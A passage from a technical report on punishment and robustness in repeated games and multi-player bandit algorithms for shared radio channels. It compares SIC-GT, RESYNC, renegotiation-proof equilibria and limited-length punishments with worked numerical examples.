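### When nobody can tell bad luck from cheating

In Capitaine and colleagues' games, the players know whose actions look suspicious. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider a cartel whose firms lack this information. Each firm chooses how much to produce and sees only the market price. A low price may mean that a firm secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. When the price falls below a trigger level, all firms produce more for a set number of periods, which drives prices down.

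In equilibrium, this threat keeps every firm from cheating, so weak demand causes every price war. The firms can work this out, but they still have to fight the war, because overproducing would become profitable if they let low prices go unpunished.

Suppose two partners' expected payoffs in each round are those of the prisoner's dilemma, but they see only whether their joint project succeeds. The project fails with probability 0.2 if both work and 0.6 if one of them shirks. If they used grim trigger, never working again after the first failure, they would cooperate for only five rounds on average, even if neither had shirked before then.

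The partners can use a milder punishment if it is still severe enough to deter shirking. A partner who shirks gains 1 and raises the probability of failure by 0.4, so each failure must reduce a partner's future reward by at least 1/0.4 = 2.5. Failures happen in 20% of rounds even if both work, so even this minimum punishment lowers each partner's average reward by 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 per round, from 2 to 1.5. More patience does not help, because the required punishment and the frequency of failures stay the same. Over a million rounds, each partner loses 500,000 although neither ever shirks.

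Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) proved a result of this kind in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting and with Uniformly Inefficient Equilibria*. In the game they study, every equilibrium falls short of the best outcome by at least a fixed amount, no matter how little the partners discount the future.

In a companion paper of the same year, Radner showed that partners who do not discount can avoid this loss by judging performance over long periods. In 100 rounds, the two partners can expect 20 failures if both work and 60 if one always shirks. If they punish only after 40 or more failures, the chance of punishing when both have worked is about 4 in a million per review. Over the 10,000 reviews in a million rounds, that chance grows to nearly 4%, and a partner could still shirk in almost half the rounds before the expected number of failures reached 40. As the horizon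 grows, the reviews therefore have to get longer and the limit has to move closer to 20 failures per 100 rounds, just as in batch testing. Learners who weight all rounds equally can use this method.

### Moving reward instead of destroying it

The partners lose so much because each failure has to hurt both of them. Suppose there are two kinds of failure. If both partners work, each kind occurs in 10% of rounds. If partner 1 shirks, the first kind occurs in 50% of rounds and the second still occurs in 10%. If partner 2 shirks, the second kind occurs in 50% and the first in 10%.

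After a failure of the first kind, partner 1 can give up 2.5 units of future reward to partner 2, and after a failure of the second kind, partner 2 can do the same for partner 1. Shirking still brings no net gain, because the shirker gains 1 but expects to give up an additional 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. If both work, each partner gives up 0.25 per round on average and receives 0.25, so both earn the full 2. Neither kind of failure proves who shirked, but the transfers work because one partner's shirking leaves a different statistical pattern from the other's.

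Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) turned this idea into a general theorem in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. As Capitaine and colleagues summarise it, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minimum, provided the signals satisfy pairwise identifiability, which means that players can statistically tell one player's deviations from another's.

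SIC-GT's signals do not satisfy this condition, because a radio that detects tampering cannot identify who was responsible. If the group could identify the cheat, it could assign the cheat the 0.7 channel and let the other two share the 0.9 and 0.8 channels. The cheat would lose 0.1 per round and each of the others would gain 0.05, so the group would still earn 2.4. The group would need a further threat to keep the cheat on that channel, but would not have to carry it out as long as the cheat complied.

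### One collision by an attacker

An attacker can exploit SIC-GT's punishment to harm the other players. *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* describes the attack, and the published version of the work, *Attacking Multi-Player Bandits and How to Robustify Them* (Mahesh, Rangi and colleagues, 2024), presents it again. The attacker needs no knowledge of the arms. It takes part in the initial count and in Musical Chairs, collides once with a randomly chosen member, and then stops transmitting. The alarm spreads, and the others spend the rest of the game punishing a player who has left.

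The theorem shows that the attack takes O(K² log T) collisions. Almost all of them happen during the initial count, when honest players also collide with each other. With five channels and a million rounds, the attacker is active for about 11,300 rounds, or 1.1% of the game, and only its last collision is a deviation.

Mahesh and colleagues prove that the regret is linear by showing that the punishers' probability of choosing the best arm stays below a limit that is less than 1 and does not depend on T, so nobody uses that arm in a fixed share of rounds. If one of the three radios is the attacker, their bound gives a loss of at least 0.017 per round. The actual loss is much larger because the two remaining radios also collide with each other. They earn 0.527 each, or 1.055 together, instead of the 1.7 they could earn on the two best channels. Over a million rounds, they lose 645,000 transmissions.

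A device running a different algorithm can do the same damage by accident. Boursier and Perchet's guarantee assumes that a selfish player knows what the others will do and does best by following the same algorithm. Mahesh and colleagues object that an outsider may not know of the shared algorithm and may use an ordinary single-player method. Its first collision with a cooperating player during exploration would start the punishment.

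Algorithms without any punishment can also incur linear regret after a brief attack. Under Musical Chairs, the attacker can occupy the best arm until all the other players have settled elsewhere and then leave it empty. Two anti-jamming algorithms by Sawant and colleagues begin by estimating the number of players. If an attacker runs the same algorithm for about log T rounds and then disappears, the two honest radios rotate over three channels instead of two and earn 1.6 per round instead of 1.7. In all these cases, the group makes a permanent decision based on a short period that the attacker can control. Punishing for the rest of the game is also such a decision, and it causes particularly high regret.

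### Restarting instead of punishing

In RESYNC, the alternative that Mahesh and colleagues propose, the players make no permanent decisions and explore again when something goes wrong. The N honest players, called defenders, are assumed to know N, their own ranks, the horizon, and the gap Δ between the N-th best arm and the next best. There may be any number of attackers, and the defenders cannot tell collisions with attackers from collisions with each other.

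The game consists of epochs of 8K × ⌈log(2K²T)/Δ²⌉ + 2N² + N rounds, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. In each epoch, a defender either explores or exploits.

1. An exploring defender cycles through all K arms in an order that avoids the other defenders. It discards readings from rounds with collisions and notes that it has to restart.
2. The exploring defenders then tell each other through deliberate collisions whether anyone has to restart. An attacker can forge such a message but cannot erase one, so if one defender lacks data, all of them learn of it.
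3. An exploiting defender rotates over the N best arms and ignores collisions until the last N rounds of the epoch. A collision in those rounds tells it to explore in the next epoch.

An attacker may hit only some of the defenders, so in the next epoch some explore while others exploit. RESYNC reserves a few rounds in which each group is certain to collide with the other, so all defenders explore together in the following epoch, whatever the attackers do. If nobody disturbs that epoch, they all return to exploiting. At most about 3C epochs are lost this way, where C is the number of rounds in which an attacker hits a defender.

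The 2022 version bounds the regret by O(CN² + CK log(K²T)/Δ²). Its proof charges at most one unit for each lost round, although several defenders can lose reward in the same round. In the published version, both terms have an additional factor of N:

O(CN³ + CKN log(K²T)/Δ²).

An attack with order log T collisions raises RESYNC's regret to at most order (log T)² but makes SIC-GT's regret linear.

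With two honest radios, five channels, a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, an epoch lasts about 71,000 rounds. If an attacker hits one radio in the last two rounds of an exploitation epoch, one radio explores in the next epoch while the other exploits, and both explore in the epoch after that. Together they lose about 69,000 transmissions before returning to the two best channels.

| Algorithm | Attack | Loss of the two honest radios in a million rounds |
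|---|---|---|
| SIC-GT | Join, collide once, leave | 645,000 |
| Anti-jamming algorithms that count players | Join the count, leave | 100,000 |
| RESYNC | Collide once at the end of an epoch | 69,000 |

A more persistent attacker can do far more damage. A single collision during an exploration epoch makes everyone explore again, so 14 well-timed collisions would keep both radios exploring for the whole million rounds, for a regret of 420,000. The bound in the 2022 proof is informative only if the horizon is at least 48CK × log(2K²T)/Δ² + 20CN². In this example, a million rounds meet that condition for only two collisions, and a billion rounds for about 1,700.

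### How good RESYNC is

Mahesh and colleagues also prove that every algorithm's regret is at least of order NC/K. Their attacker picks an arm at random and occupies it for C rounds. With probability N/K it is one of the N best arms, and the defenders then lose at least Δ in each of those rounds. Mahesh and colleagues call RESYNC order-optimal up to logarithmic factors because its regret also grows in proportion to C. But the constants are very different. In the example with two radios, the lower bound is 0.04 per collision, while one well-timed collision adds 69,000 to RESYNC's regret.

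If the radios know their number and ranks, as RESYNC assumes, the rotation in Selfish-Robust MMAB may well defend them with less regret, because its players do not react to collisions. But unlike RESYNC, that algorithm requires radios that can measure a channel's quality even when they collide.

In the experiments with RESYNC, five defenders shared ten arms for 100,000 rounds, and results were averaged over 20 runs. Two attackers each occupied an arm for the first 3,000 rounds and for another 3,000 starting in the middle of the game. RESYNC's regret stopped growing after about 6,000 rounds, rose again between rounds 50,000 and 56,000, and then stayed flat. The regret of SIC-MMAB and of the Musical Chairs algorithm grew linearly. The comparison did not include SIC-GT. The exploration phase was set to 3,000 rounds, but for the smallest gap allowed, 0.05, the theorem's formula would have required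 about 538,000, more than five times the length of the whole game. The experiments therefore support the idea of restarting more than they support the proven guarantee.

A second algorithm, RESYNC2, is for radios that can distinguish an attacker's collision from a defender's, for example by the acknowledgement signals they receive. The defenders can then exchange messages that nobody can forge, and they don't need to know in advance how many they are or what their ranks are. A collision during exploration wastes only 2K rounds (ten in the example), and the defenders never restart after exploration. RESYNC2's regret is O(KCN + KN log(K²T)/Δ²).

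### A selfish player can exploit the restarts

Boursier and Perchet warned that a selfish player can pose as a jammer to drive the others off the best arm. RESYNC does not allow this directly, because defenders keep to their rotation while exploiting. But a selfish player can profit from the restarts.

Suppose three radios run RESYNC and one of them is selfish. If all three exploit, each earns 0.8 per round. While the two honest radios explore, they spend equal time on every channel, including the bad ones, and earn 0.64 each. They also move on a fixed schedule, so the selfish radio always knows which channels are free. The best channel is free in three rounds out of five, and in the other two the second- or third-best is free. By always taking the best free channel, the selfish radio earns between 0.84 and 0.86 per round, depending on the order of the channels.

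A deviating radio can keep the others exploring by colliding with just one of them once per epoch. With three radios, Δ is 0.2 and an epoch lasts about 17,800 rounds, so the deviator needs fewer than 60 collisions in a million rounds. Over those rounds, it gains at least 40,000 transmissions, while each honest radio loses 160,000. The gain per round is constant, so RESYNC is an ε-Nash equilibrium only if ε grows linearly with T.

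RESYNC limits the damage from a few hostile collisions, and SIC-GT removes the incentive for selfish ones. Neither does both.

### Attacks when arms have different values for different players

*Heterogeneous Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits Robust To Adversarial Attacks* (Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) extends the defence to players who value arms differently. Its algorithm also works in epochs. The players first explore in a fixed order and discard readings from attacked rounds. They then search for the best assignment by trial and error. A player content with its arm usually stays there, and a discontent player chooses at random. Finally, the players use the assignment that has most often left them content, for a period that doubles each epoch.

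The regret is of order (log T)^(1+δ) + W, where δ can be any small positive number and W is the number of rounds in which someone attacked at least one arm. Each attacked round therefore adds only a constant amount of regret, whereas under RESYNC one collision can waste a whole epoch.

This result depends on strong assumptions. The players have unique identities and can exchange one-bit messages in on the order of log T rounds that no attacker can disturb. In every round, each arm must have some chance of not being attacked. During exploration, a player treats a reward of zero as proof of an attack, which would not work for a radio whose transmissions sometimes fail without an attack. All players must follow the common policy, so the algorithm does not protect against a player who misstates its values.

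### Learners who make one early mistake

If a learner's partner follows grim trigger, trying a single wrong action may end their cooperation permanently. In *On the impossibility of achieving no regrets in repeated games* (2012), Schlag and Zapechelnyuk found that when regret includes opponents' reactions, no-regret play is impossible if even one player is slightly responsive.

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) give a simple example in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*. Alice chooses between two actions, and Bob has two matching actions and a safe one. Alice earns 1 whenever Bob plays safe. Otherwise, she earns 2 if their actions match and 0 if they do not. One possible Bob plays his first action until Alice chooses her second, and then plays safe forever. Another possible Bob plays his second action until Alice chooses her first, and then plays safe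 forever.

Alice can earn 2 per round with either Bob, but only if her first move is the one he expects, and she has to make it before she has seen him act. If she chooses wrong, he gives up on her, though not out of hostility. The best she can do is toss a coin, which earns her an average of 1.5 per round, for an expected loss of 500,000 over a million rounds.

Forgiveness alone does not solve the problem. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner open-ended if the long-run average reward Alice gets from sticking to an action is the same whatever happened before, including her own mistakes. They prove that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with every such partner. In their proof, Alice and Bob each choose one of N actions and earn 1 if they match. Bob knows Alice's algorithm, and his strategy depends on whether the algorithm ever settles on an action.

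- If Alice eventually settles, Bob plays at random until she has almost certainly done so. From then on, he matches only the action she was least likely to settle on. With ten actions, she probably misses it and earns about 0.1 per round instead of 1. Her average loss is at least about 0.8.
- If Alice never stops exploring, Bob predicts how long she will stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and would match her afterwards, but by then she has almost always moved on. With ten actions, she loses about 0.9 per round.

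An algorithm can also decide at random whether to settle. Loftin and Oliehoek combine the two strategies to show that, with ten actions, for any algorithm some open-ended partner can make it lose at least about 0.32 per round. For some algorithms, no computer program could carry out Bob's strategy, so a learner might still succeed against all partners that are programs.

Known algorithms succeed if Bob's reactions settle within a fixed time, whatever happened before. Grim trigger violates this condition, and so do some ordinary learners. In fictitious play, for instance, a player responds to how often its partner has chosen each action. If Alice has chosen her first action a thousand times, she must choose the second more than a thousand times before Bob follows. A learner that tried the second action for only a few hundred rounds would conclude it was worthless.

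In all these results, the learner starts without knowing its partner's strategy. If a group publishes its punishment rule, an honest newcomer doesn't have to break the rule to discover it. Loftin and Oliehoek instead suggest assuming that the partner reacts to Alice only if it expects to gain by it. If Bob is sure that Alice will always choose her first action, grim trigger earns him no more than always matching that action, and requires a more complicated program.

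## Making the punishers willing to punish

A threat deters a selfish player only if that player expects the others to carry it out. SIC-GT prescribes the punishment, but each punisher gives up much of its reward by obeying. If the other players can change their algorithms as freely as the deviator can, they may drop the punishment, and the threat won't deter a deviator who foresees this.

### What an ε-Nash equilibrium leaves out

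Game theorists use subgame perfection to check such threats. A subgame is the rest of the game after some sequence of past moves. Strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium if they are a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those reached only after someone has broken the rules. A threat is then credible in the sense that no punisher could gain by backing out alone. Grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition because, once both players defect in every round, a player who went back to cooperating would earn 0 instead of 1.

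The ε-Nash property is weaker because it assumes that the others will punish. It can also hold when a player secretly plans to refuse to punish. If everyone else follows SIC-GT, a punishment starts only by mistake, with probability of order KM log T/T. Refusing to take part then gains the player at most T, so it adds only about KM log T to the player's expected reward. An ε of order log T is large enough to cover this, however much the player would gain once a punishment had begun.

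Boursier and Perchet leave subgame perfection to future work. Capitaine and colleagues show that only one of the two versions of test-then-punish achieves it, the one that tests in batches. The definition would need adapting for SIC-GT because its players see only their own collisions and so do not share one history. Each player would have to do the best it can given its beliefs about what the others have seen.

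### A punisher's best move in the four-arm example

SIC-GT's punishment fails the test when the arms' means differ a lot. With means of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a punisher who switched to the unguarded third arm would earn 0.2 per round instead of 0.097, which adds up to 103,000 more over a million rounds.

If one punisher leaves, the remaining punisher benefits even more. It chooses the 0.9 arm with probability 0.877 and no longer collides with the other punisher there, so it earns 0.9 × 0.877 ≈ 0.789 per round, compared with the 0.467 it earned by cooperating. If both leave, nobody guards the best arm and the deviator can move there. A deviator who expects the other two to settle for the 0.3 and 0.2 arms can therefore expect to earn 0.9 per round.

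When the arms are similar, the temptation nearly disappears. With the three radios, the deviator moves to the 0.5 channel, and a punisher earns between 0.525 and 0.529 on each of the three channels it guards. Picking the best of them would gain it less than 0.002 per round. But a radio can't distinguish a false alarm from a genuine one. After a false alarm, all three radios punish and earn 0.344 each, though any of them could earn 0.5 by moving to the 0.5 channel.

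### A punishment that enforces itself

The group can remove the temptation by making every arm in use equally good for every player. Boursier and Perchet do not consider this rule, but it needs only a small change to their formula. If all M players choose arm k with probability p_k, a player on that arm expects μ_k × (1 − p_k)^(M−1). Setting this to the same value v on every arm in use gives

p_k = max(0, 1 − (v/μ_k)^(1/(M−1))),

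and v is the number for which these probabilities add up to exactly 1.

In the four-arm example, with three arms in use, the condition is

3 − √v × (1/√0.9 + 1/√0.3 + 1/√0.2) = 1.

The bracket is about 5.116, so √v ≈ 0.391 and v ≈ 0.153. The fourth arm's mean is below v, so no player chooses it. The players choose the other three arms with probabilities 0.588, 0.286 and 0.126. A player who moved permanently to one of these three would still earn 0.153, and one who moved to the fourth would earn 0.1, so no player gains by switching.

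These probabilities are the symmetric mixed equilibrium of a single round, and playing them in every round gives no player a new reason to deviate. Modica (2025) proves in *notes for repeated games* that playing a one-round equilibrium after every history is always subgame perfect, whether or not the game has a last round. This is because a player's action in one round doesn't change how the others play in later rounds, so the player can do no better than its best reply in the current round.

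The deviator now earns 0.153 per round instead of 0.231, and each punisher earns 0.153 instead of 0.097. The new rule's cap, v, is never higher than γμ̄, the cap that SIC-GT's formula aims for. By Lemma 13, the probabilities that enforce γμ̄ add up to at most 1, and a lower cap requires higher probabilities. Since the probabilities that enforce v add up to exactly 1, v is at most γμ̄. v is also the lowest cap that punishers can impose if they all use the same probabilities and choose independently. After a false alarm, each player earns 0.153 under this rule and 0.040 under SIC-GT's.

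It isn't always better for the punishers. For the three radios, v is 0.394. The deviator earns less than the 0.5 it could get under SIC-GT, but the punishers' reward also falls, from 0.527 to 0.394, because the deviator now competes with them for the good channels.

As long as all the players follow these probabilities, none of them would earn more on average by always choosing a single arm, so the punishment no longer adds to their external regret. But each player in the four-arm example still loses 0.314 per round compared with cooperation, so the punishers' loss remains linear in the number of rounds. Over a million rounds the group loses about 942,000, only slightly less than the 975,000 under SIC-GT.

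An attacker that deviates can also bring back the punishers' external regret. It earns 0.153 on any of the three arms, so it can pick the one that hurts the others most without earning less. If it stays on the 0.9 arm, each punisher earns 0.083 but would earn 0.214 by moving to the 0.3 arm. The rule is self-enforcing only if the players expect the deviator to randomise like everyone else.

### Who raises the alarm

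Players may also have a reason not to start the punishment. Someone has to raise the alarm, and in SIC-GT perhaps only one player has seen the evidence, such as the sender of a message that came back altered. Suppose the deviator wants the 0.9 arm. If the sender raises the alarm, it earns 0.153 per round under the mixed equilibrium, or 0.097 under SIC-GT's own rule. If it says nothing and shares the next two arms with the third player, it earns 0.25.

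A self-interested player would therefore keep quiet, and the others could not punish its silence because they would not know what it saw. They could reward players for raising the alarm, but that would encourage false alarms. The classical theory mostly avoids this problem by assuming that everyone sees every move.

### Rewards for those who punish

Switching permanently to the mixed equilibrium is an instance of Friedman's threat to return to a one-round equilibrium. Friedman discussed only ordinary Nash equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin point out that these strategies are also subgame perfect. The punishment can be no harsher than the worst one-round equilibrium, so it cannot support every outcome that a harsher threat could.

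To use a harsher punishment, the group has to give the punishers another reason to take part. One approach is to threaten them too. Anyone who fails to punish becomes the next target, anyone who fails to punish that player becomes the target after that, and so on. Aumann and Shapley, and independently Rubinstein, proved that such a chain works if players do not discount the future. Fudenberg and Maskin show how it can fail when players do discount it. In their example, the punishment holds the offender to 0 per round but leaves the punisher with −2. Each punishment therefore has to be enforced by the threat of a longer one, and eventually the added rounds are too far in the future to matter. A fixed last round limits the chain in a similar way.

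Their own solution replaces the chain with a reward:

1. The players cooperate until one of them deviates.
2. The others hold that player to its minimum for long enough to wipe out its gain.
3. From then on, each of the others receives slightly more than it would have received in this phase had it been the target itself.

If a player deviates in the second or third phase, the second phase restarts with that player as the target. A punisher accepts the loss from punishing because quitting would forfeit its bonus.

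In the four-arm example, a group that knew who had deviated could carry out SIC-GT's punishment for 1,000 rounds and then put the deviator on the 0.2 arm permanently. The other two would take turns on the 0.9 and 0.3 arms and earn an average of 0.6 each per round. A punisher that switched to the 0.2 arm during the punishment would gain at most 103. If the group then treated that punisher as the new deviator, it would earn 0.2 per round instead of 0.6 and lose that gain within 258 rounds.

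This arrangement still works with a fixed horizon, because a single round of the bandit game has several equilibria. When each player has one of the three best arms to itself, nobody can gain by moving, so the players have no reason to abandon the final phase even in the last round. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the only equilibrium of a single round, so players defect in the last round, and promises of future reward then fail in each earlier round too. Fudenberg and Maskin mention earlier work showing that games with more than one single-round equilibrium can support cooperation even over a finite number of rounds.

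The remedy works only if the group can reward the punishers without rewarding the offender. Fudenberg and Maskin give the example of a game in which three players each choose one of two options, and all three earn 1 if their choices agree and 0 otherwise. Two players can hold the third to zero by choosing different options, but they then get zero as well, and any later reward for them would go to the offender too. In every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game, each player earns at least 1/4 per round, which is the average if all three choose by tossing coins. In the bandit, players can earn different amounts, but a group that does not know who deviated cannot exclude that player from the reward.

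### Short, severe penalties

Abreu developed punishments that can work without a known culprit. Abreu (1988) explains in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* that, in general, players need only an initial path and a set of punishment paths. In the simple version, there is one punishment path for each player. Any deviation by a player, whether from cooperation or from a punishment, starts that player's path from the beginning, regardless of what happened earlier.

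If the same punishment path follows whoever deviates, the players don't need to know who deviated. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2010) quotes Abreu's description of the best two-phase punishments of this symmetric kind as a stick followed by a carrot. The players go through a harsh phase together, then return to the most attractive cooperation they can credibly sustain. They accept the harsh phase because refusing would delay that return.

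In the four-arm example, such a penalty could have two players collide on the 0.9 arm in every round while the third uses the 0.3 arm, with the roles rotating. Each player earns 0.1 per round on average, less than under the mixed equilibrium. A player who skipped a collision could earn 0.2 on the free third arm. But if the penalty then restarted, cooperation, which earns each player an average of 0.467 per round, would resume at least one round later. Even the deviator therefore does better by taking part. Each player would lose about 110 in reward over three hundred rounds of this penalty, compared with 314,000 over a million rounds of the mixed equilibrium.

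The weak point is again that the scheme relies on players to report what they observe. Only the abandoned partner notices that the collision did not happen, and since it has just earned 0.9 as a result, it has no reason to restart the penalty. This problem would disappear if everyone could see all the moves.

### Would the group call the punishment off?

Subgame perfection ensures only that no player gains by backing out of a punishment alone. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that players who can talk may agree to back out together. Suppose the punishment for cheating in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is that both players defect forever. After one player cheats, the other can propose that they overlook it and keep cooperating, which both prefer to the punishment. If they believed cooperation could last before the cheating, one instance gives them little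 reason to stop believing it. But if players expect to be forgiven, the threat of punishment no longer deters them from cheating.

According to a review of *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989), the punishments in the standard proofs are rational for a punisher only if the original deviator would punish it for being lenient. A deviator that has just been forgiven seems unlikely to do that, which makes the objection more pressing.

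Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where they would all be better off switching to a continuation that their strategies prescribe at some other point. Bernheim and Ray arrived at the same definition independently. It rules out permanent mutual defection as the punishment for breaking mutual cooperation. It also rules out the mixed equilibrium as a punishment in the bandit, because that equilibrium leaves all three players with 0.153 per round, and each would gain 0.314 by agreeing to return to the rotation. They could negotiate the return by colliding, which is how they send their other messages.

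The solution is to make the deviator bear the loss from punishment. For two patient players, Farrell and Maskin prove that an outcome survives renegotiation if there is a punishment for each player that gives the offender less than that outcome does, even when it responds as well as it can, and gives the other player at least as much. Van Damme (1986), in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, shows that such punishments always exist in that game, so renegotiation eliminates none of its subgame-perfect outcomes. Early notes for Farrell and Maskin's work contained the opposite claim, and they acknowledge the correction in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989).

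With this report's payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, the offender would do penance by cooperating for two rounds while the other player defects. Including the original defection, the offender earns 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 over three rounds instead of 6. The other player earns 0 + 3 + 3 = 6, the same as without the offence. It has no reason to cancel the penance, because it earns 3 per round instead of 2. If the offender defected in the first round of penance, it would earn 1 instead of 0 but delay by one round the return to mutual cooperation, where it earns 2 per round. The other player's loss no longer grows with the length of the game.

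In other games, fewer cooperative deals survive renegotiation. In Farrell and Maskin's model of two firms that choose how much to produce, a deal that maximises joint profit survives only if each firm gets more than a ninth of that profit. If the firms set prices instead, each needs almost a third. In a variant of stone, paper, scissors, the winner earns 1 and both players get nothing from a tie. Two players who took turns winning would average 1/2 each, but no renegotiation-proof equilibrium gives them more than the 1/3 they get by choosing at random. This is because the offender can earn at least as much as the punisher whatever the punisher does, so no punishment hurts only the offender.

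Radios that have not identified the culprit are in a similar position, because any rule that treats them all alike hurts them all. If they had identified it, they could immediately use the assignment from the reward phase. The table compares the options in the four-arm example.

| Punishment | Deviator earns | Each punisher earns | Gains by leaving alone? | Would all three cancel it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
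| SIC-GT's rule | 0.231 | 0.097 | Yes, 0.103 | Yes |
| Mixed equilibrium | 0.153 | 0.153 | No | Yes |
| Deviator on the 0.2 arm | 0.200 | 0.600 | No | No, the punishers gain from it |

In the last row, two players who could falsely blame an innocent third for a deviation would each gain 0.133 per round, so the group would need evidence that accusers cannot forge. Under collective punishment, accusers suffer with everyone else. The economist Kiho Yoon extends Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem to anonymous players with a scheme that finds the deviator and punishes only that player, for a limited time. Yoon concludes that anonymity alone is no obstacle to cooperation and distinguishes it from noisy observation and scattered information, which are the kind of difficulty SIC-GT faces.

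### More than two players, and penalties for proposing mercy

Farrell and Maskin doubt that their definitions suit groups of three or more, because some members could make a deal without the rest. *Collaboration in Social Networks* (Dall'Asta, Marsili and Pin, 2011) describes such a case. Three people can each make a contribution that lowers their own payoff by, say, 0.5 and raises each of the other two's by 1. Players 1 and 2 threaten to stop contributing if player 3 does. If player 3 stops, players 1 and 2 each earn 0 by carrying out the threat and 0.5 by continuing to contribute, so player 3 can ignore the threat and earn 2.

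Strictly speaking, their threat is subgame perfect, since once player 1 has stopped contributing, player 2 gains nothing by contributing alone. The two would abandon the threat only by agreement. If contributing costs more than 1, the threat is credible even when they can make such an agreement, because two contributors cannot cover their costs without the third.

Players might also deter renegotiation. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, a player who proposes cancelling a punishment can expect later play to harm the proposer and reward whoever refuses. Farrell and Maskin discuss a related idea of Asheim's, in which a player who agrees to waive a punishment risks that the other will cheat and then insist on the original rule. It is unclear how far such results apply to radios. The Cambridge Endowment for Research in Finance (CERF, 2025) describes a model of renegotiation whose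 main result applies only to two agents who do not randomise their punishments, whereas SIC-GT has at least three agents, and they do randomise.

### Software that cannot change its mind

A device with fixed software punishes as programmed, whether or not punishing is worthwhile. If every owner must choose an algorithm before the game and cannot replace it, the ε-Nash property may be enough for the group. SIC-GT contains no instruction to end the punishment, so devices running it cannot renegotiate once punishment begins.

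But the threat exists because somebody might replace their algorithm, and the other owners may well be able to replace theirs too. In the four-arm example, a punishing device earns about a fifth of its normal reward, so its owner has good reason to reset it. A manufacturer that controls all the devices could end the punishment with one update. A deviator who expects this will not take the threat seriously. Locking the software solves that problem but also keeps the devices punishing after a false alarm or after an attacker has left.

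It may be enough that some devices are locked. Fudenberg and Maskin study finite games in which each player has a small chance of being "crazy", meaning that it follows grim trigger whatever its interests. A self-interested player has reason to behave like a crazy one, because deviating would reveal that it is self-interested and end the cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, with a 1% chance that the other player is locked into grim trigger, their argument supports cooperation as long as at least 300 rounds remain. With three players and comparable payoffs, the argument requires about 30,000 remaining rounds, because it relies on the 1 in 10,000 chance that both of the others are locked.

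Agents that keep learning are not locked. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) prove that if such agents start close enough to a subgame-perfect equilibrium, they are very likely to stay there and keep its threats. The proof requires that the players see each other's moves and remember a limited number of rounds, and that the equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who departs from it loses reward. The mixed equilibrium is not strict because each player is indifferent between three arms, so a small error in its estimates would fix it on one of them. Within a single round, the assignment that leaves the deviator on the 0.2 arm is strict, since any player who switched arms would lose at least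 0.1.

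## Choosing how long to punish

SIC-GT punishes until the last round, although a much shorter punishment can cost a deviator more than it gained. The shortest punishment that still deters depends on two numbers. G is the most a deviator can gain before the punishment takes effect, including anything it earns while the others detect the deviation, spread the alarm and estimate the arms. d is the least it loses in each punished round compared with cooperation. A punishment of L rounds costs the deviator at least dL, so deviating does not pay if

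L ≥ G/d.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a defector gains 1 by defecting, then loses 1 in each round of mutual defection that follows. One round of punishment cancels the gain, and a second leaves the defector with a net loss.

### The calculation for four arms

Boursier and Perchet do not consider limited punishments, but their bound supplies d. In the four-arm example, it guarantees that a deviator loses about 0.102 per round, out of the 0.467 it would earn by cooperating. If G is 500, the punishment must last

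L = 500/0.102 ≈ 4,900 rounds.

The two punishers together lose 0.739 per round when the deviator uses its best arm, or about 3,600 over the whole punishment. If they punished permanently, they would lose 739,000 over a million rounds, about 200 times as much.

The guaranteed d allows for errors in the punishers' estimates. With exact estimates, the deviator loses 0.236 per round, so about 2,100 rounds are enough and the punishers lose 1,600. But if the punishers chose that length and had misjudged the arms, the deviator might still gain from cheating.

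For a given G, the punishers' total loss depends on how much each of them loses per unit the deviator loses. Under SIC-GT's rule with exact estimates, this ratio is 0.369/0.236, or about 1.6. In the mixed equilibrium from the previous section, all three players lose the same amount, so the ratio is 1. By playing this equilibrium, the group could cancel a gain of 500 in about 1,600 rounds, and the two punishers would lose 1,000 between them.

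A value of 500 for G applies if the punishers already know the arms fairly well. If they have to estimate the arms first, G can reach about 15,500. The punishers would lose about 134,000 in total by estimating the arms and then punishing long enough to cancel that gain, though they could reuse their estimates next time.

During the final rotation, G is very small. A collision reveals the deviation immediately, and the alarm takes three more rounds. Even if the deviator had the 0.9 arm to itself in all four rounds, it would gain only 1.7. Punishing it for 17 rounds would cancel that gain, and the punishers would lose about 13.

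All these lengths assume that every deviation is detected. If a deviator escapes notice half the time, the punishment has to be twice as long to have the same expected effect.

### How many punishments the group can afford

Under SIC-GT, a cheat can gain on the order of log T, and d does not depend on the horizon, so L is also of order log T. N punishments therefore add on the order of N log T to the group's regret, which stays sublinear as long as N grows more slowly than T/log T.

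This may help only when the horizon is very long. The table is based on G = 36 × log T, which is about 500 for a million rounds, and on the punishment being triggered √T times.

| Rounds (T) | Length of each punishment | Number of triggers | Share of the game spent punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4,900 | 1,000 | All of it (there is room for only 204 punishments) |
| 1 billion | 7,300 | 31,623 | 23% |
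| 1 trillion | 9,800 | 1 million | 1% |

This result does not hold if false alarms occur at a constant rate, because their number then grows in proportion to T. The loss remains linear, but shorter punishment can make it much smaller. If each of the three radios' sensors wrongly reports a collision once in a million rounds, SIC-GT's permanent punishment loses the group about 935,000 transmissions over a million rounds, or 39% of its possible total. The guaranteed d is 0.144, so a G of 500 requires about 3,500 rounds of punishment. Each false alarm then loses the group about 4,750 transmissions. The group can expect three false alarms, for a total loss of about 14,000 transmissions, or 0.6%.

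### Deviations near the end

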